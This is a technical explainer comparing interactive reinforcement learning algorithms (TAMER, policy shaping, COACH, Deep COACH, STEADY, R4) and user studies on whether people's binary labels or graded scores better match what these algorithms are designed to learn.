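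With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each additional "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), here 4, so two labels give odds of 16 to 1. Twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones give the same 0.94 as two "right" labels alone.

If only one action in the state can be right, evidence for one action counts against the others. Griffith and colleagues then make the probability of an action proportional to C^Δ × (1−C)^S, where S is the sum of Δ over the other actions. The odds of action a over action b are then (C/(1−C))^(Δ(a) − Δ(b)). With C = 0.8, if *forward* has Δ = 2 and *back* has Δ = −1, the odds of *forward* over *back* are 4³, or 64 to 1.

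Policy shaping, unlike TAMER, also uses a programmed reward. Griffith and colleagues combined the labels with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The system estimates the probability that each action is best by drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often each action has the highest value. It then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the result to choose an action.

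Suppose the system's own experience gives *forward* a probability of 0.3 and *back* 0.7, while two "right" labels for *forward* give it 0.94 and *back* 0.06. The products are about 0.28 and 0.04, which rescale to a probability of 0.87 for *forward*. A single "right" label would have raised it only to 0.63. The trainer's influence depends on how much evidence the labels provide and how sure the system already is.

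Silence leaves Δ unchanged, because the model includes no assumption about when people choose to give feedback. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues examined how to interpret silence in policy shaping, according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018).

The formula doesn't use the size of a score. A designer who wants to use graded scores has to either convert each one to "right" or "wrong" or count a strong score as several labels. Counting +4 as four labels would multiply the odds by 256 when C = 0.8, which makes sense only if the trainer meant "I am very sure" and not "this matters a lot".

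A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that Advise still turns labels into values because it counts them. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, since the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with Δ, just as it rises with estimated value in many reinforcement learning algorithms. But Δ measures the strength of the evidence about an action, not the action's value. It keeps growing as the trainer repeats the same label, even though the repetition doesn't make the action more valuable.

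Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They compared it with three methods that first convert labels into numerical rewards. The figures below give the gain in total reward over a learner without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Range of the three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
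| Labels every action, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Labels every action, always correctly | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
| Labels every action, correct 55% of the time | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −2.87 to −0.33 |
| Labels half the actions, correct 80% of the time | Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.18 to 0.25 |

When the labels were nearly random, Advise disregarded them because it had the correct value of C. The other methods had no such parameter, and their settings had been tuned for perfect labels. The simulated teacher also made its errors independently and treated a single action in each state as right, exactly as the formula assumes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Advise uses policy labels well, but it did not test whether people supply such labels.

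With real people, someone has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8 and the algorithm assumed 0.55, the labels hardly helped, because two "right" labels gave a probability of only 0.60. Assuming the teacher was always correct sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, particularly when labels are scarce.

Counting also requires the system to return to the same state, which seldom happens with camera images. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network on noisy binary labels to predict whether an action is right. In simulation, it did at least as well as the alternatives on average.

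### COACH: the score as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's scores depend on what the learner did before, and they built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on that finding. An actor-critic algorithm normally learns both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of value (the critic) that is used to judge the policy's choices. In COACH, the person replaces the critic.

The update comes from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters θ. If ρ is the expected return, the direction in which to change θ is its gradient:

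∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Q is the action value under the current policy. Because ∇π(a|s) equals π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s), the inner sum is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the system can estimate it by acting. After each action, it moves θ in the direction that makes the action more probable, ∇log π(a|s), by an amount proportional to Q(s,a).

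Subtracting a number v(s) that depends only on the state makes no difference on average. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so Σₐ ∇π(a|s) v(s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0. If v(s) is the state value V(s), the multiplier Q − V is the advantage. COACH replaces it with the person's score f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

In the corridor, let θ be the preference for *forward* over *back* in s1, and let p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) be the probability of going forward. The rule then has two cases:

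After *forward*: θ ← θ + α f (1 − p)

After *back*: θ ← θ − α f p

For a random learner, p = 0.5 and the advantages in s1 are +0.65 and −0.65. With α = 1, a score of +0.65 after *forward* raises θ from 0 to 0.325 and p from 0.50 to 0.58. A score of −0.65 after *back* has the same effect. Positive scores make the action more likely, negative scores make it less likely, and the size of the score sets how far the policy moves.

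This also explains why praise should shrink. With two actions, V(s) is p × Q(s, forward) + (1 − p) × Q(s, back), so the advantages are:

A(s, forward) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, forward) − Q(s, back))

A(s, back) = −p × (Q(s, forward) − Q(s, back))

As p approaches 1, the advantage of *forward* approaches zero, however much better it is than *back*. In s1, the advantage of *forward* falls from 0.65 for the random learner to 0 for one that always goes forward, while the advantage of *back* ends at −0.9. A trainer who reports advantages should therefore praise a good action less as it becomes habitual, but still scold a rare mistake in full.

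A trainer who reported exact advantages, though, would never scold a robot for a mistake it always makes. If the robot always steps back, stepping back has an advantage of 0, because it is the robot's usual behaviour. People do scold habitual mistakes, as the negative scores for the "alright" dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment suggest. COACH can accommodate this, because the derivation allows the trainer to subtract any standard v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The trainer can therefore judge the robot against a higher standard than its current average without changing the average direction of learning.

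### Eligibility traces and the TurtleBot

A robot that makes about 30 decisions a second cannot get a score for each of them. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace, a running record e of what the system has recently done:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α f e

At each step, the algorithm multiplies its trace of past actions by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and adds the latest action. A score makes all the actions in the trace more or less likely, with recent ones affected most. To allow for reaction time, the algorithm adds each action to the trace only after a fixed delay.

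If the scores are exact advantages, the trace makes learning noisier but does not bias it, because the advantages of later actions average to zero whatever the system did earlier. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact in a proof for E-COACH, a variant that restores the discount factor missing from COACH's update.

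MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the authors trained it, using a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. The +1 and −1 scores used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 score used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve the weight, so it rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session.

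The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away from it, then to do the same with a cylinder, so that it would go back and forth between them when both were present. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then pressed +4. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the other two.

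One failure shows how the two algorithms differ. The trainer first taught a TAMER robot to stay still in front of the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large score. The trainer then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for staying still, it drove forward.

This happens because of how TAMER updates its predictions. Suppose the predicted scores were 6 for staying and 4 for moving forward, and the step size was ½. A reward of 1 for staying would lower its predicted score to 6 + ½ × (1 − 6) = 3.5, which is less than 4. In COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely. Praise that fades as the robot improves will therefore cause problems for TAMER but not for COACH.

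The comparison favoured COACH, however, because COACH's designers chose the tasks and the trainer deliberately let praise fade. It was also a case study without performance figures. The convergence result for COACH guarantees only a policy that no small change would improve, and only if people's scores are action values minus a baseline for the state. Bahrpeyma's review lists no formal guarantee for policy shaping or Deep TAMER.

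### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks. As in Deep TAMER, they trained the image-processing layers in advance and stored the feedback for reuse. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with a score of +1 or −1. The algorithm computes a separate eligibility trace for each window.

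Reusing old scores is a problem because the policy has changed since the system took the scored actions. Deep COACH multiplies each action's contribution by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the system took it. This corrects for how often the policy takes the action, but does not correct the score. If a person praised a step because it was better than the robot's usual behaviour last week, the stored score is still +1 after the step has become routine and its advantage has fallen to zero.

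Deep COACH also always takes the most probable action, although the derivation of its update requires it to sample actions from its policy. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this mismatch because trainers find it hard to judge a robot that acts randomly. They added a strong incentive to keep the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few scores could change which action was most probable. The trainer therefore sees a robot that acts consistently, while the underlying policy gives the actions nearly equal probabilities. An action's advantage over the visible behaviour can then be quite different from its advantage over the underlying policy.

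Two of the paper's authors trained the system in Minecraft, giving it fewer than 100 scores over 10 to 15 minutes. Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reliably learned the first task, walking to a gold block. The original COACH, with a linear model on the same image features, sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, and further feedback could not change this. The other task was to patrol the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned this with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER stopped often and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned.

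The trainers gave mostly negative scores at first, and then fewer scores, positive or negative, as the system improved. COACH's designers would expect this pattern, but the trainers knew the algorithm, so it is weak evidence about how other people would score.

### Shifting and stretching the scale

The three algorithms also differ in how much they depend on where a trainer puts zero and how spread out the scores are. Suppose a trainer uses a scale from 0 to 10 and scores *back* 3 and *forward* 9 in s1.

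A TAMER learner starts with predictions of 0. If it tries *back* first, the prediction for *back* rises above 0 and the learner never tries *forward*. Subtracting 5 from every score turns the 3 into −2, so the learner switches to *forward* after one mistake. Once it has tried both actions, its choice depends only on the order of the predictions, so the zero point no longer matters. Doubling every score from the start doubles all of a linear model's predictions and keeps their order. Problems arise when the trainer's scale changes during training, as it did with the TurtleBot.

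Policy shaping needs a dividing line between "right" and "wrong". With the line at 5, one of the two scores becomes "wrong" and the other "right". If a generous trainer gives 6 and 10 instead, both become "right" and the labels no longer distinguish the actions.

If a COACH learner picks *back* and *forward* with equal probability and has a step size α of 0.1, a raw score of 3 after *back* changes θ by −0.15, which strengthens the wrong action, and a raw score of 9 after *forward* changes it by +0.45. The average change is +0.15. Subtracting 5 from each score makes the changes +0.10 and +0.20, which also average +0.15. The shift therefore cancels out over many steps, but with raw scores a run of early mistakes can still teach the wrong habit. In Deep COACH the shift need not cancel out, because a system that always takes its preferred action never collects scores for the other one. Stretching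 the scale in COACH has the same effect as increasing α.

| Algorithm | Training target | Natural form of evaluation | Same amount added to every score | Every score multiplied by the same positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Deep TAMER | The trainer's own score, often likened to Q* | Graded score on a steady scale | Harmless once the system has tried every action; before that, it can stop the system from trying better ones | Same ranking of actions in a linear model; may affect how fast a neural network learns |
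| Policy shaping (Advise) | Policy label | Binary label | Harmful if it moves a score across the line between right and wrong | No effect if the line is at zero |
| COACH | Advantage over the current policy | Graded score, positive or negative, relative to recent behaviour | Cancels out on average but makes learning noisier | Same as changing the step size |
| Deep COACH | Sign of the advantage | Binary label, with silence as zero | Can lock in the preferred action if it turns blame into praise | No effect if only the sign reaches the algorithm |

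## Do binary labels or graded scores track the training targets better?

TAMER and COACH can accept any number as feedback, but researchers have mostly tested them with two or three possible values. One reason is a common belief that people are bad at giving numerical scores. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that people usually give "nonoptimal" numerical rewards. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues tested this belief by asking one group of people for binary labels and another for graded scores on the same robot behaviour. They compared both with the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH are designed to estimate.

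### Ninety people and a button

The robot had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. At each step the gripper moved about 4 to 5 centimetres left, right, forward, backward or down. The researchers recorded the robot following a partly trained policy and cut the recording into three-second clips, each showing one action. In order, the 100 clips made up six attempts, three of them successful.

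Yu and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Mechanical Turk. Forty-five clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other 45 chose a number from 0 to 10. Everyone watched the 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

The scale had no negative numbers because a minus sign would have shown people where "bad" begins and given graded scores an unfair advantage. The instructions showed a human pressing the button to avoid suggesting a standard for the robot.

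Graded scores took almost no extra time. Participants spent an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds on the binary version and 29 minutes 56 seconds on the graded one.

### Judging the same clip twice

Since the two sets of clips were identical, a perfectly consistent person would have given the same 100 answers both times. The table compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected from choosing every answer uniformly at random.

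| Form of evaluation | Average self-agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

People matched their earlier binary labels far more often than their earlier scores. When scores within two points of each other counted as a match, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that graded scores are about as consistent as binary labels if one allows small mismatches.

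Two points is a generous allowance, though, because it covers up to five of the 11 possible scores. Chance agreement rises further if a person uses only part of the scale. Someone who picked numbers from 5 to 9 at random would match an earlier score exactly 20% of the time, within one point 52% of the time and within two points 76% of the time. Those figures are close to the real ones. Binary labels have the same problem, since someone who randomly answered "good" 86% of the time would also reach 76% agreement. Most participants used both high and low values, so they were probably not answering like this. Still, a correlation between each person's two sets of answers would have measured consistency better, and the researchers did not report one.

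People's standards also drifted. The average answer changed by more than 0.05 for 33 of the 45 people giving binary labels (counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0), and by more than half a point for 41 of the 45 giving scores. Of these 74 people, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher. The robot's actions had not changed, so neither had their action values, advantages or policy labels, and an algorithm using any of these targets would have to treat the drift as error.

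One possible exception is a person who scores relative to the robot's usual behaviour. This person first has to learn what that behaviour is, so after watching three failures in six attempts, they might expect less of the robot and praise it more the second time. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that people expected the robot to do well at such an easy task. Neither explanation accounts for the 26 people who became harsher.

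### Differences between people

The researchers also compared each participant with the 44 others in the same group. On average, a person's binary labels differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others, while a person's graded scores differed significantly from those of 84.4%.

These percentages come from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which pools each person's 200 answers and checks whether one person's tend to be higher than another's. The test does not compare answers clip by clip, so the percentages don't show how much people disagreed about the robot. Suppose one trainer gives 2, 4 and 6 to three actions and another gives 5, 7 and 9. They agree completely about which action is best, but over 200 clips the test would count them as different. It would count two people who each call half the clips "good" as alike, even if they chose opposite halves.

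The gap between 58.1% and 84.4% therefore doesn't show that people giving scores disagreed more about which actions were good. Part of it may come from the feedback formats. In this test, two people's binary labels can differ only in their share of "good" answers, whereas scores can also differ in how people spread them over the scale. The result matters most for an algorithm that learns from several people. If it pools their raw scores, an action may seem better merely because a generous person judged it.

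When graded scores diverge, the cause may be partial credit more than disagreement about success. In the card-game experiment by Georgiou and colleagues, successful attempts had a mean score of 9.87 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Failed attempts had a mean of 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36.

### Three targets and a rank correlation

To compare the feedback with training targets, Yu and colleagues needed action values, and action values need a reward. Theirs gave the robot 0.4 to 0.5 for a move towards the button and took away the same amount for a move away from it. Pressing the button earned 10, and going down in the wrong place cost 1. From the resulting Q function they calculated one quantity for each algorithm:

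TAMER: Q(s,a) / Σₐ′ Q(s,a′), the action's share of the total over all five actions in that state

Policy shaping: the action's rank by Q among the five, from 0 to 4

COACH: the advantage, A(s,a)

They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, one replaces each number in a list by its position when the list is sorted, with tied numbers sharing the average of their positions. The ordinary correlation between two such lists of positions is then 1 if they have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals

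ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two positions.

A rank correlation suits human scores because it uses only their order, and the researchers note that people may not see the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7. However, it ignores the size of the gaps, which is the main thing a graded score can add to a label. A trainer who scores three actions 1, 2 and 10 gets the same rank correlation as one who scores them 1, 9 and 10, although COACH would learn quite different things from the two trainers.

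The researchers had expected graded scores to do worse. They found no significant difference for any of the three quantities:

| Quantity compared with the feedback | p-value for binary labels against graded scores |
|---|---|
| Normalised action value (TAMER) | 0.97 |
| Action rank (policy shaping) | 0.75 |
| Advantage (COACH) | 0.81 |

A p-value of 0.97 means that if the two forms were equal, 97% of such studies would find a difference at least as large as this one. It doesn't measure how high the correlations were, since two weak correlations can be as similar as two strong ones. Yu and colleagues show the correlations only in a plot, without numbers.

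The self-agreement figures suggest an upper limit for the binary labels. If a person calls half the clips "good" in each session and repeats 76.3% of the labels, the correlation between the two sets of labels is 2 × 0.763 − 1, or about 0.53. If the errors in the two sessions are independent, no fixed quantity can have a correlation with those labels above √0.53, or about 0.73. The actual correlations may have been much lower.

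### How large a difference could the study have missed?

A non-significant result does not prove that two things are equal. With 45 people in each group, this kind of test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the correlations vary from person to person. It has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

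The high p-values mean that the observed differences were close to zero. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be up to about half a standard deviation in either direction. If people's correlations had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, one form could still be better by 0.1 on average. The results are enough to reject the claim that graded scores are far worse than binary labels, but not to show that the two forms are equally good.

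The comparison also puts binary labels at a disadvantage. A list with only two values contains many ties, so it can't fully match the order of a list with many values. Even if a trainer labels exactly the better half of a long list of actions "good", the labels' rank correlation with the true order is only 0.87. If the trainer labels the best 90% "good", the correlation is at most 0.52. Graded scores without errors could reach 1.

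Graded scores start with this advantage but had the same correlation as binary labels, presumably because people scored inconsistently or ordered the actions differently from Q. Equal correlations therefore do not mean that people judged equally well in both forms. The result fits a trade-off in which a finer scale lets people express more distinctions but also make more small errors.

### What were people trying to report?

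The study is less informative about which training target people had in mind. All three quantities come from the same Q function, so they normally differ only in how they compare actions from different states, and even there they are much alike. The two-state corridor shows how close they are:

| Quantity | s1, forward | s1, back | s2, forward | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 |
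| Q* divided by the sum in that state | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.448 |
| Action rank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A* | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 |

Suppose one trainer gives these four actions scores of 7, 3, 9 and 2. The rank correlation of those scores is 1 with the normalised action value, 0.95 with the advantage and 0.89 with the action rank. Another trainer labels the actions good, bad, good and bad. Those labels have a correlation of 1 with the action rank, 0.94 with the advantage and 0.89 with the normalised value. Both trainers' answers correlate highly with all three targets, and the best match depends on how many values the trainer could use, even though both trainers might have had the same opinion of the robot.

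Dividing by the sum removes much of the difference between an action value and an advantage. In the longer corridor, the best action four steps from the goal had a lower Q* (7.29) than the mistake one step from the goal (8.1). After division, the best action gets 0.55 and the mistake gets 0.45, so they rank in the same order as their advantages. TAMER does not do this division.

The division also fails when the values in a state add up to a negative number. If two actions have values of −1 and −2, dividing each by their sum gives 1/3 and 2/3, so the worse action gets the higher number. This may not have affected many clips. A fully trained robot can nearly always reach the button and collect 10 points, which should keep most of its action values positive unless it discounts later rewards heavily. Negative values would be more common in a partly trained robot's Q function. Yu and colleagues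 give neither the discount factor nor the range of the values, so it is unknown how much this affected the scores.

The other two quantities also differ from their algorithms' training targets. The action rank gives the second-best of five actions 3 points out of 4, while a policy label would give it none. The researchers' hypothesis refers to a fully trained policy, which suggests that they calculated the optimal advantage. COACH instead uses the advantage over the learner's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues expect praise to fade as the learner improves, but the recording cannot test this because the robot in it never improves.

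The reward in the button task makes the targets still harder to separate. Every move towards the button earned points and every move away lost them, so even the one-step reward ranked most actions correctly. A person who judged each move by its immediate reward would usually have given the same answer as one who foresaw the whole path to the button. Their answers would have differed in a task with a reward only at the end, like the corridor.

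### Later studies

Three later studies compared graded scores with a measure of performance, but none collected binary labels from a separate group. Two of the studies come from the same laboratory at Tufts University.

*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares two questions answered on the same scale of 0 to 100. In an online experiment, one group of 18 people scored a robot's performance as it made tea, while another 18 estimated how much of the task was complete. The table gives the average answer at the last step of each run.

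| What happened in the run | Performance score | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but finished | 62.7 | 89.0 |
| The robot stirred without a stirrer | 23.1 | 61.3 |
| The robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 91.0 | 23.4 |

The score in the last row is hard to reconcile with an action value. The robot cannot make tea if it carries on without the cup, so the expected return should have been low, yet people gave almost the same score as for the perfect run. They seem to have graded how well the robot performed the latest movement. A policy label and an advantage also leave out how good the robot's position is, so they fit better than an action value does. They still don't fit exactly, because the right action was to go back for the cup. This is better evidence about what people's scores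 mean than the three correlations in the button study, because the candidate targets would give different scores here.

The researchers also asked 40 passers-by to steer a robot arm that added a topping to ice cream. Each person then watched a replay of their own attempt and gave a performance score and a progress estimate at ten points in the replay. For the 32 people in this analysis, progress estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 with a reward function learned from the demonstrations, compared with 0.19 for performance scores. Progress normally rises throughout a successful attempt, so it will correlate strongly with any learned reward that also rises, which may partly explain the high correlation.

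*CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher correlation for graded scores than 0.19. In that study, 46 people rated a simulated robot from −2 to 2 after every 30 actions as it assembled a nut or prepared coffee. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.563 with the total reward over those 30 actions, again using a reward function derived from expert demonstrations. The studies differ in their tasks, scales and reward functions, and in the range of behaviour people saw, which affects any correlation. The simulated robots had received three different amounts of training, whereas 34 of the 40 ice-cream attempts succeeded.

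Fang and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the ratings. Given only the reward, it predicted the exact rating 32.6% of the time. Adding the person's answers to a questionnaire on matters such as personality and experience with robots raised this to 55.8%. The improvement shows that much of the variation in graded scores is a stable difference between people, which an algorithm could correct for if it were given each scorer's identity. Personality and experience need not explain that difference, however. Each person contributed about 100 ratings, and the researchers divided the ratings at random between training and test data, so most people appeared in both. The network could have used the questionnaire answers to recognise individuals and then learned how generous each one was.

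All these correlations treat a reward function as the truth. The designers' reward for the button task did not include smoothness or safety, so if a participant marked down a jerky movement towards the button, the analysis counted that as an error. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated stretches of simulated behaviour and often gave different ratings to stretches that had earned similar rewards. The researchers see this as a sign that people value things the programmed reward leaves out, but careless rating would look the same in a correlation. One could tell the two apart by checking whether a person departs from the reward in the same way when shown the same behaviour again, which the repeated clips in the button study would allow.

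## What is gained and lost when people score on a finer scale?

A trainer who can choose between a 6 and a 9 can express more than one who can only click "good", but a model benefits only if it uses the difference. Whether it does depends largely on the loss function, the formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the scores. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small, so the choice of loss determines which property of the scores the model learns.

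### What each loss function recovers

Suppose people call a behaviour "good" with probability q, and a model predicts "good" with probability p. The usual loss for binary labels is cross-entropy, whose expected value here is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the model learns the share of "good" labels. For graded scores, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and score. Its expected value is

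(prediction − mean score)² + variance of the scores

The model can't change the variance, so its best prediction is the mean score. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, the mean is the share of "good" labels, and the two losses recover the same quantity. The extra information comes from the scale, as three behaviours scored by ten people each can show:

| Behaviour | Scores | Share above 5 | Mean score |
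|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine 6s and one 1 | 90% | 5.5 |
| B | nine 10s and one 1 | 90% | 9.1 |
| C | six 10s and four 4s | 60% | 7.6 |

If everyone calls a score above 5 "good", binary labels cannot separate A from B. They also rank A above C, while the mean scores rank C above A. C is better if the scores measure value, but A has more support if the training target is a policy label, because nine out of ten people approve of it.

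The mean score is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in value. Suppose that for one trainer, scores of 3, 5 and 7 stand for values of 0, 8 and 10, so the step from 3 to 5 is worth four times the step from 5 to 7. One action always earns a 5, and another earns a 7 six times out of ten and a 3 otherwise. The second action has the higher mean score, 5.4, but its average value is only 6, compared with 8 for the first. A model trained with squared error would therefore rank the second action higher, even though the first is worth more to the trainer.

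Ordinal methods avoid this assumption by using only the order of the grades. They learn that 7 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 3, however unevenly the trainer spaces them. But the order alone doesn't determine which of the two actions is better. If grades of 3, 5 and 7 stood for values of 0, 2 and 10, the order would be the same, but the second action would be better, with an average value of 6 against 2.

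### STEADY: a sign and a confidence

Yu and colleagues used the scores from their button-pressing study to test a compromise. Their algorithm, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), converts each graded score into a positive or negative label and a number for how much to trust that label. It assumes that a person's scores fall into two groups, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour the person dislikes, but not where on the scale those groups lie.

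STEADY first splits a person's first 20 scores into a positive group, which holds the scores above their average, and a negative group, which holds the rest. It then tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The distance between the groups is the smallest average shift that would turn one set of scores into the other. If the positive group is {8, 9} and the negative group is {2, 4}, a new score of 5 counts as negative, because the distance is 4.83 with the 5 in the negative group and 4.33 with it in the positive group. A 6 would count as positive. For a harsher person whose groups are {4, 5} and {0, 1}, even a 3 would count as positive.

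If a new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' means, STEADY also swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one, unless the new score is one of those two. This is meant to reduce the overlap between the groups.

The confidence depends on where the score lies in its group. Suppose the positive scores are spread evenly from 6 to 10, with a mean of 8, and the negative scores have a mean of 3. For a score on the far side of its group's mean, the formula is:

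confidence = 1 + share of the group between the two means + share of the group between its own mean and the score

Half of the positive group lies between 3 and 8, and a quarter lies between 8 and 9, so a 9 becomes +1.75. For a score on the near side, the published formula subtracts the first share instead of adding it, so a 7 becomes +0.75 and a 6 becomes +1. But a 6 is closer to the negative group and should count for less than a 7, so the formula may contain a misprint.

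Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. The best possible return was 14 and the worst −50. The table gives STEADY's lead over four other ways of using the feedback, with 45 learners for each.

| Feedback given to TAMER | STEADY's lead in average return |
|---|---|
| Binary labels | 4.22 |
| Raw graded scores, minus 5 | 5.12 |
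| Graded scores turned into labels, with the line at 5 | 4.99 |
| Graded scores turned into labels, with the line at the mean of the last 20 | 6.07 |

The raw graded scores did slightly worse than the binary labels, so a finer scale alone did not help TAMER. The last row shows that moving the dividing line to suit each person did not help alone either. STEADY chooses the line differently and also adds a confidence, but Yu and colleagues did not test its labels without the confidence, so we can't tell which change produced the gain. The experiment covered only one simple task, with 700 states, and every learner trained on feedback about the same recorded attempts. STEADY might do less well with a nearly perfect robot, because it would still divide the scores into two groups even if the person liked everything.

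### How many grades should a scale have?

The number of useful grades also depends on the loss. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on ratings of short clips, using from two classes ("bad" and "good") to eight. Their training target is the clip's return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards the model predicts for each step. They rescale the returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.

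The model then needs boundaries between the classes. If a person has rated ten clips and called three "bad", five "ok" and two "good", the algorithm sorts the clips by predicted return and places one boundary between the third and fourth and the other between the eighth and ninth. A harsher person gets different boundaries, so a general tendency to rate high or low does little damage as long as the model learns from one person at a time. For a clip with a rescaled return of R, the probability of a class with boundaries a and b is proportional to

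exp(−k (R − a)(R − b))

where a larger k means that the model expects fewer rating errors. The exponent is positive between the boundaries and negative outside them, and it is largest halfway between them. Training uses cross-entropy to make the person's actual ratings as probable as possible.

In a study by White and colleagues, one author rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using each number of classes from two to eight. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues think eight classes are too many for a person to give each one a clear meaning. But the result comes from a single expert, with three runs for each number of classes.

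Simulations by White and colleagues show that human error is not the only possible cause of the decline. A program rated the clips without error, using the true reward, yet more classes gave worse results for a simulated four-legged robot, though they gave better results for a simulated walking robot. White and colleagues suspect that the worse results came from spacing the class boundaries evenly over the whole range of possible rewards, which can leave some classes almost empty.

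White and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people that compared binary ratings with pairwise comparisons. The ratings led to similar or better performance, and people gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Because the study used only two rating classes, it did not test finer scales.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* traces part of the problem to White and colleagues' loss. The loss treats a rating as most probable when the predicted return is halfway between that rating's boundaries, so training pulls the predicted returns of all clips with the same rating towards that midpoint. If a trainer rates both a decent clip and an excellent one "good", the loss penalises a model for predicting different returns for them, even when their true returns differ.

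The alternative in that paper, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), uses ratings as an order. At each training step, it draws one clip from every rating class, predicts their returns, ranks them from 0 upwards and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but their predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

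Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no gradient for training the model. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the predicted returns. The loss depends only on the ranks, so clips in the same class can have quite different returns.

A theorem in the paper shows that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated clip. The theorem assumes that people rate without error according to a fixed reward function, that the model can represent this function, and that the soft ranks are accurate. Under these assumptions, R4 never rules out the person's true reward function, whereas White and colleagues' loss can. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the true function, because many reward functions may order the rated clips correctly but score unrated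 behaviour differently.

When ratings contain errors, the numbers on the scale matter again, even for R4. The paper's noise analysis finds that clips are best ranked by the average of the ratings they would receive. Suppose one clip always gets a 2, while another gets a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 0 otherwise. The averages are 2 and 1.8, so the first clip ranks higher. If a trainer adds an unused class just below the top one, the 3s become 4s, the second average rises to 2.4 and the order reverses. R4's result is therefore safest when errors don't change which clip has the higher average rating.

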